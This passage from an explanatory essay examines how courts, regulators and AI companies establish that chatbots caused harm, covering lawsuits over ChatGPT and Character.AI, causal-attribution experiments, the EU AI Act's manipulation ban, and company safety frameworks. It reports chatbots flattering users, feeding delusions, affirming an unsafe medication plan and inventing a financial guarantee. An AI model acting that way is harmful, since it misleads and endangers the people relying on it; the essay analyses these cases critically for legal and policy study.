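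The other link, from ChatGPT to her decision to stop, is easier for OpenAI to dispute. Her reason for wanting to stop came from her own life, and ChatGPT at first recommended consulting her doctor, according to Bored Panda's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. But someone who asks 158 times whether her plan is safe doesn't seem to have a settled intention, and a different answer to any of those questions might have changed her mind.

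Her family's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have made prescription advice as firmly off-limits as reproducing copyrighted text. EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice* (2026) reports that they also point out that OpenAI already had a newer model, GPT-5, which the company had found safer in conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance. That finding doesn't show how GPT-5 would have handled a question about epilepsy drugs. OpenAI's statement that newer models recognise urgent situations better may still help the family, since it suggests that a safer design was possible.

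The experiments on sycophancy bear on general causation, but as Sen notes, they don't prove that sycophancy caused Wan's death.

One set of chats can also raise several causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025, and both estates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the two lawsuits continue separately. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's.

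### What a settlement establishes

When a company settles a lawsuit without admitting liability, the dispute ends without anyone deciding whether its product caused the harm. Suppose a company's lawyers think it has a 90% chance of winning at trial, but losing would cost $50 million and the trial itself would cost $3 million either way. Settling for less than $8 million would then cost less, on average, than going to trial. The company might also pay to keep internal documents out of the newspapers. The family may accept less than it thinks the claim is worth because it can't face years of litigation.

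The settlement in Garcia's case is therefore poor evidence of whether Character.AI caused her son's death. American courts generally don't let lawyers use a settlement to prove liability for the disputed claim. The judge's earlier ruling on product liability can still influence other courts, but it doesn't bind them. The settlement does show that the company thought it was worth paying to end the lawsuit, and that may change how it designs its products even if no court ever rules on what caused the death.

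### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided a case about psychological harm in which a young woman accused Meta and Google of designing Instagram and YouTube to be addictive. The jurors concluded that the companies knew their products were dangerous and failed to warn of the danger, and awarded her $6 million, according to Psychiatric Times.

To award damages for negligence, jurors also had to find that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. Meta's lawyers had blamed her troubled home life, but jurors could accept much of that argument and still find against Meta. They could consider her years of use as a whole, without identifying a particular post or evening that harmed her. The same approach would suit the case of the saver who talked to a chatbot about money every week for two years.

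The verdict applies to one woman, and higher courts can review it. Only nine of twelve jurors have to agree in a California civil case. The verdict doesn't settle whether social media harms young people in general, or whether a chatbot caused anyone's death.

A failure-to-warn claim also raises the causal question of whether a warning would have changed anything. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its effect on their opinions. A chatbot company could cite that result to argue that a warning would have made no difference, but it would then have to explain why it relied on disclaimers to keep users safe.

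States can often sue without having to prove that a company's product harmed a particular person. In another case that month, a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer-protection laws by concealing risks to children, and the penalty was $375 million. For such a claim, a state generally has to show that the company misled consumers, which is much closer to proving a process harm than to proving that one child's life went worse as a result. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and that many of their claims resembled those against Meta.

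### How lay people assign causality

Jurors bring intuitions about causation to these cases. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments that tested such intuitions in people in the UK and the US. Participants read a story in which someone hacks bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses.

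In one version, a user asks an AI system to make money and the AI decides by itself to hack the accounts. Participants rated the AI at 80 and the user at 42. When the user ordered the hacking, the ratings were 62 for the AI and 82 for the user.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles: the AI gave the instructions and a person carried them out. This version is the closest to persuasion. When the AI told the person to hack the accounts, participants gave the person a causal rating of about 83 and the AI a rating of about 57. An AI that gave the order was rated about 26 points lower than a human who gave the same order. When the AI only told the person to make money and the person chose to hack, the AI's rating fell to 25.

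Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party. When the AI had ordered the hacking, their estimates for the AI and the person didn't differ detectably, yet they still considered the person much more of a cause. So they were not simply applying the but-for test. They seem to have given extra weight to the person's freedom to refuse, much as courts do when they treat a deliberate choice as an intervening act.

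These results would worry a family suing over advice that someone followed. But the person in the story is a thief, and jurors may judge a grieving family's daughter very differently. Unlike jurors, participants also read a short description that left no doubt about who had done what, and they didn't have to discuss it with anyone. In a separate experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer as a major cause, and the user's rating fell while the AI's hardly changed. A family's lawyers would therefore have good reason to focus more on the company's decisions than on the chatbot's replies.

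### Whether transcripts make proof easier

Cases about chatbots are arguably easier to prove than most claims of influence. When a friend, a salesman or a preacher talks someone into a bad decision, there is usually no record, and witnesses remember the conversation differently. A chatbot's words are on file, along with the user's replies and often the times. Lawyers therefore don't have to rely on memory, which matters because people often misremember their earlier opinions.

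The most valuable passages are probably those where the person hesitates. If the saver had typed "I think I'll leave it where it is", received the false guarantee, and replied "Oh, in that case I'll move it", she would have strong but not conclusive evidence that the guarantee changed her mind.

A full record also makes it tempting to quote selectively. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. Either side could fill a long document with accurate quotations that favor its case. Lawyers might do better to agree before reading on which messages to sample, such as every exchange about medication in Wan's last two months.

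Even a complete chat transcript leaves out much of what affected the person. It includes a phone call with a parent or a search result only if she mentions it, and someone who is ill may describe events that never happened.

With a transcript, unlike a remembered conversation, engineers can also give the same messages to a different model and see what it would have replied. The man in Shah and Morrin's case tried this after he recovered, and the other model suggested that he speak to a doctor. A court could order a more careful test, using the original model if the company has kept it and repeating the test many times because replies vary. But that would show only what the chatbot would have written, not how the user would have responded, and this man says he was ignoring his doctors at the time.

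## What regulators and AI companies accept as proof

Regulators deciding whether to ban a chatbot, and companies deciding whether to release one, can consider its likely effects on a large number of people, whereas a court that awards damages has to decide what happened to a particular person.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited selling or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if several other conditions hold. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. It must do so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its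 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

This wording covers everything the saver's brother has to prove: that the chatbot changed her decision, that it did so by weakening her autonomy, and that she is worse off. Authorities could rarely use the ban if they had to prove all of that about one person. But the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, set a lower standard. Authorities need a "plausible" causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm, and they can act before any of the effects occur.

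The guidelines don't prescribe particular studies. The last column of this table suggests evidence that would bear on each clause.

| Clause | What the Commission accepts | Evidence that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A prohibited technique | How the system behaves, even if nobody intended it to manipulate | Transcripts, training objectives, the company's tests of different wordings |
| Material distortion of behaviour | A substantial effect, or an aim or capacity to produce one | Randomised trials |
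| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | A substantial reduction, usually judged for an average member of the group affected | Tests of what people understand after honest and manipulative conversations |
| A decision not otherwise taken | A plausible link between technique and decision | A comparison with the same chatbot without the technique |
| Significant harm | Harm that is reasonably likely and that the company could have foreseen | Customers' losses, complaints, the vulnerability of users |

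The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could require more proof. For instance, the clause about the decision refers to "causing" people to take it, and a strict judge might read that as requiring that someone actually took it.

### When an invented fact is a prohibited technique

Suppose the saver lives in an EU country and the chatbot gives her the false guarantee, though nobody at the company intended it to. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would not count this as manipulation, because nobody intended it. The European Commission disagrees, because a system can learn manipulative or deceptive techniques from its training data, or from training that rewards it for replies people like.

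A generative AI system that merely "hallucinates" (produces false statements nobody intended) may fall outside the ban if the company has told users about the system's limitations, built in safeguards, and not aimed it at sensitive contexts. The Commission gives health, education and elections as examples of such contexts.

The saver's case would therefore depend on what the company did before she opened the chat. The company trained the chatbot to increase transfers and never checked its accuracy, so it would struggle to argue that the guarantee was an accident. A general-purpose chatbot with a clear disclaimer and decent safeguards might give her the same guarantee and cost her the same £6,000 without breaking the rule. This is close to Klenk's view that manipulation is a kind of carelessness.

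### The dispute over subliminal techniques

The original proposal for the Act covered only subliminal techniques. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) explains why this worried many ethicists and lawyers. In psychology, a subliminal stimulus is one strong enough to affect what a person does but too weak for them to notice. Briefings for the proposal gave the hypothetical example of an inaudible sound in a lorry's cab that keeps the driver driving for longer than is safe.

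In principle, this narrow definition is easy to test. Researchers could play the sound to a random half of a group of drivers, check that they can't report hearing it, and compare how long each half keeps driving. But according to Bermúdez and colleagues, subliminal effects are weak, if they exist at all, and tend to vanish within a tenth of a second. A sound that is subliminal for a tired driver may also be audible to an alert one.

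A ban on these techniques alone would have missed much more common practices. Uber discouraged drivers from ending their shifts by telling them they were, say, $6 short of $40 in earnings. Drivers could read the message but may not have noticed how the arbitrary target was influencing them. Bermúdez and colleagues, whose work Huawei funded, wanted a definition broad enough to cover such cases. Industry groups feared that a very broad definition would force companies to run extensive checks on any system that affects people's decisions.

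Lawmakers eased the dispute by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to the final text, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as broadening the text's scope. The European Commission also reads "subliminal" broadly. In its view, a technique can qualify if the person is unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on her decision. Its examples include images flashed too quickly to see and "misdirection", or drawing attention to one thing so that people overlook another.

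On that reading, the biased writing assistant that Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested might count as subliminal, even though its suggestions were visible on the screen. The order in which a chatbot lists two funds might also count. People so often fail to notice what influenced them that this part of the definition excludes very little, and the clauses on distortion and harm have to separate the serious cases from the trivial ones.

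### Informed decisions and significant harm

According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Few users could meet that last requirement even with an honest chatbot. It makes more sense to compare how well people understand their choice after a manipulative conversation and after an honest one. Suppose that after an honest conversation, 90% of savers know that the share fund can lose money, but only 55% know this after a conversation that includes the guarantee. That would be strong evidence of impairment, and nobody would have to say whether they felt manipulated. The test wouldn't work for the true but alarming line about inflation, since both groups would give correct answers.

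Authorities normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. If that is difficult to assess, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised, they can examine its effect on specific people. Because a chatbot writes something different for every user, this exception could become the usual approach, which would bring back much of the difficulty of proving what happened to one person. Even then, the Commission would ask whether the system was *capable* of undermining that person's autonomy, which is easier to show than that it did.

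The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission sets no minimum sum, but considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A loss of £6,000 out of £20,000 would probably count if thousands of customers had suffered it, but this is less certain for one saver whose fund may recover. The Commission disregards harm from outside factors that a company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The company could therefore blame the stock market, although anyone who sells a share fund can foresee that share prices will sometimes fall.

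If the shares suit the saver and do well, the ban doesn't apply, however the chatbot persuaded her to buy them. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because its users suffer only temporary discomfort and their health improves. So a process harm alone isn't enough for the ban to apply. The Commission also wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly, because the fines are so high.

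### Consumer law's lower standard

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers how businesses treat consumers, an authority has to show that a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that she would not otherwise have taken. It doesn't have to show significant harm or, as the European Commission notes, prove that any consumer's behaviour changed.

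The average consumer is a legal standard, a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Judges and officials decide how such a person would typically react. They don't need a survey showing that some percentage of customers fell for the claim, although the Commission encourages them to use behavioural research. This makes cases much easier to bring, but it can also let an official's guess replace evidence. That is risky because research on what persuades people has produced surprising results. In the experiments on political persuasion, for example, presenting many facts worked better than storytelling or sympathetic listening.

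A false guarantee should fail this test easily, but the alarming wording is more debatable. The Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision, and in 2024 it accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's choices. A regulator would still have to explain why a true figure about inflation distorts a decision about savings, since the figure may equally well inform that decision.

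American law is similar. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to show that the practice actually deceived anyone. Omissions count too, which might help in the case of the saver who talked to a chatbot about money every week for two years. The chatbot told her nothing false, but the company never told her that it had trained the chatbot to sell shares. The agency can also challenge a practice as unfair, but then it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it.

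### Google's threshold for manipulation

AI companies also set standards for themselves. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it defines a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without precautions. The latest version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, labels the manipulation threshold "exploratory". A model reaches it if it is manipulative enough to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in important contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

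Google DeepMind defines added harm as harm beyond what would happen without generative AI, so a model can count as adding harm even if a rival's model would have done just as much.

The threshold wouldn't cover the saver's case, because it concerns people who misuse a model to cause large-scale harm, such as a group running a fraud or propaganda campaign, not a chatbot that invents a guarantee by itself. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers models that might evade human control, but none covers manipulation.

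Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes harmful manipulation among the four main risk areas that the framework covered for that model. The manipulation tests were early versions of the experiments on investments, policy and health supplements described above. The EU's rules mainly concern outcomes, but Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, counted manipulative replies as well as changed decisions because a model's behaviour is what testers can observe most reliably before its release. They also hoped that manipulative replies would predict changed minds, which would let companies monitor the replies alone, but the replies didn't do so consistently.

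These experiments are a sensible basis for a release decision, but the conclusion goes far beyond what they tested, because the participants had very little at stake and the threshold concerns severe harm to society. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed decisions "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people whom the model persuaded fairly. A model that used accurate facts to persuade smokers to quit could score very well.

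The framework doesn't define how large a change in belief counts as substantial, and Google decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. A review from the research organisation GovAI, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but criticises the limited role of outsiders, whom the company may involve "as needed".

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

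OpenAI, by contrast, no longer tracks persuasion as a risk category in its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from late 2023, listed it as one of four categories. At the highest level of persuasion risk, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released in April 2025, tracks only three categories. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now handles persuasion in other ways, including its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

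The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion is measurable, at least in experiments, but it fits the last criterion less well because its effects usually build up slowly and people can reverse many of their decisions. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about speed, but uses it to argue against very costly security measures rather than against having a threshold.

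Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. That is reasonable if regulators are ready to handle it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected strongly that persuasion wasn't even on the new list of risks for further research. Investigating misuse also works best when there is somebody to catch, such as a group running fake accounts, and is less likely to uncover a chatbot that slowly leads a cautious saver to take more risks.

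Regulation may have brought the subject back. OpenAI has since published a separate framework for meeting its obligations in California and the EU, according to the GovAI review. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed, lists harmful manipulation among the risks companies must assess.

A company's framework is also a poor guide to how its models behave. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how often models try to persuade people of conspiracy theories and harmful ideas when told to. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude had improved and Google's Gemini had got worse, even though Google was the company with a threshold for manipulation. That threshold concerns how much a model can change people's minds, while this test counts attempts, so the result doesn't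 show that Google broke its rules.

### Acting without proof of individual harm

The best argument for these lower standards is that small effects on many people can do serious damage that no individual could prove. Suppose a chatbot uses a misleading sentence with a million savers, and the share who switch funds rises from 20% to 21% as a result, an extra 10,000 people. If they lose an average of £500 each, the sentence has cost them £5 million. But 210,000 people switched in total, so if the sentence deterred nobody from switching, the chance that it changed any given switcher's decision is about 5%. Each of them would probably lose in court and the company would keep using the sentence, whereas a regulator with the trial results could stop it.

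Companies also hold most of the evidence. The staff who tested several wordings on savers and kept the one that moved the most money had run a randomised experiment. Its results are better evidence of an average effect than anything an outsider could easily produce. A rule based on likely effects lets a regulator use those results, but it might also discourage companies from running such tests. To avoid rewarding companies that don't test their chatbots, regulators would have to make testing compulsory.

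Critics reply that the same calculation would apply if the sentence were true and useful. An accurate explanation of inflation might also influence 10,000 savers, and many of them would be better off. A rule that treated any large change in behaviour as suspect would discourage companies from letting chatbots give good advice about smoking, vaccines or pensions. The European Commission tries to avoid this by exempting "lawful persuasion". But it describes persuasion as explaining the AI system's aims and workings, providing accurate information and helping people weigh it up, which is more than most human advisers do. A cautious company might stop its chatbot from recommending anything.

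The other objection is that these rules can punish a company when nobody has suffered. Many safety rules do the same, and few people object when an inspector closes a restaurant kitchen before anyone falls ill. But an inspector can measure a fridge's temperature, whereas officials reading the same transcript may disagree about whether it was manipulative, much as the raters for HumanAgencyBench disagreed about AI replies. A fine of 7% of turnover shouldn't depend on such a judgement alone.

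It makes sense to act against false statements of fact without proof that a customer believed them. Anyone can check whether a fund has a guarantee, and banning invented guarantees doesn't restrict fair persuasion. The case for acting without proof is weaker when statements are true but work through emphasis or emotion. A regulator should then at least have a trial showing that the wording leaves people with a worse understanding of their choice, or leads them to decisions they reject once someone explains how the wording influenced them. Two years of one-sided encouragement would be harder still to regulate, because a trial would have to last about as long.

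None of this would return the saver's £6,000. She can complain to the national authority under the AI Act, and it may fine the company, but the fine doesn't go to her. American consumers can't sue under the federal ban on deceptive practices, though many state laws let them sue. To get compensation, the saver will usually have to show that the chatbot caused her own loss.
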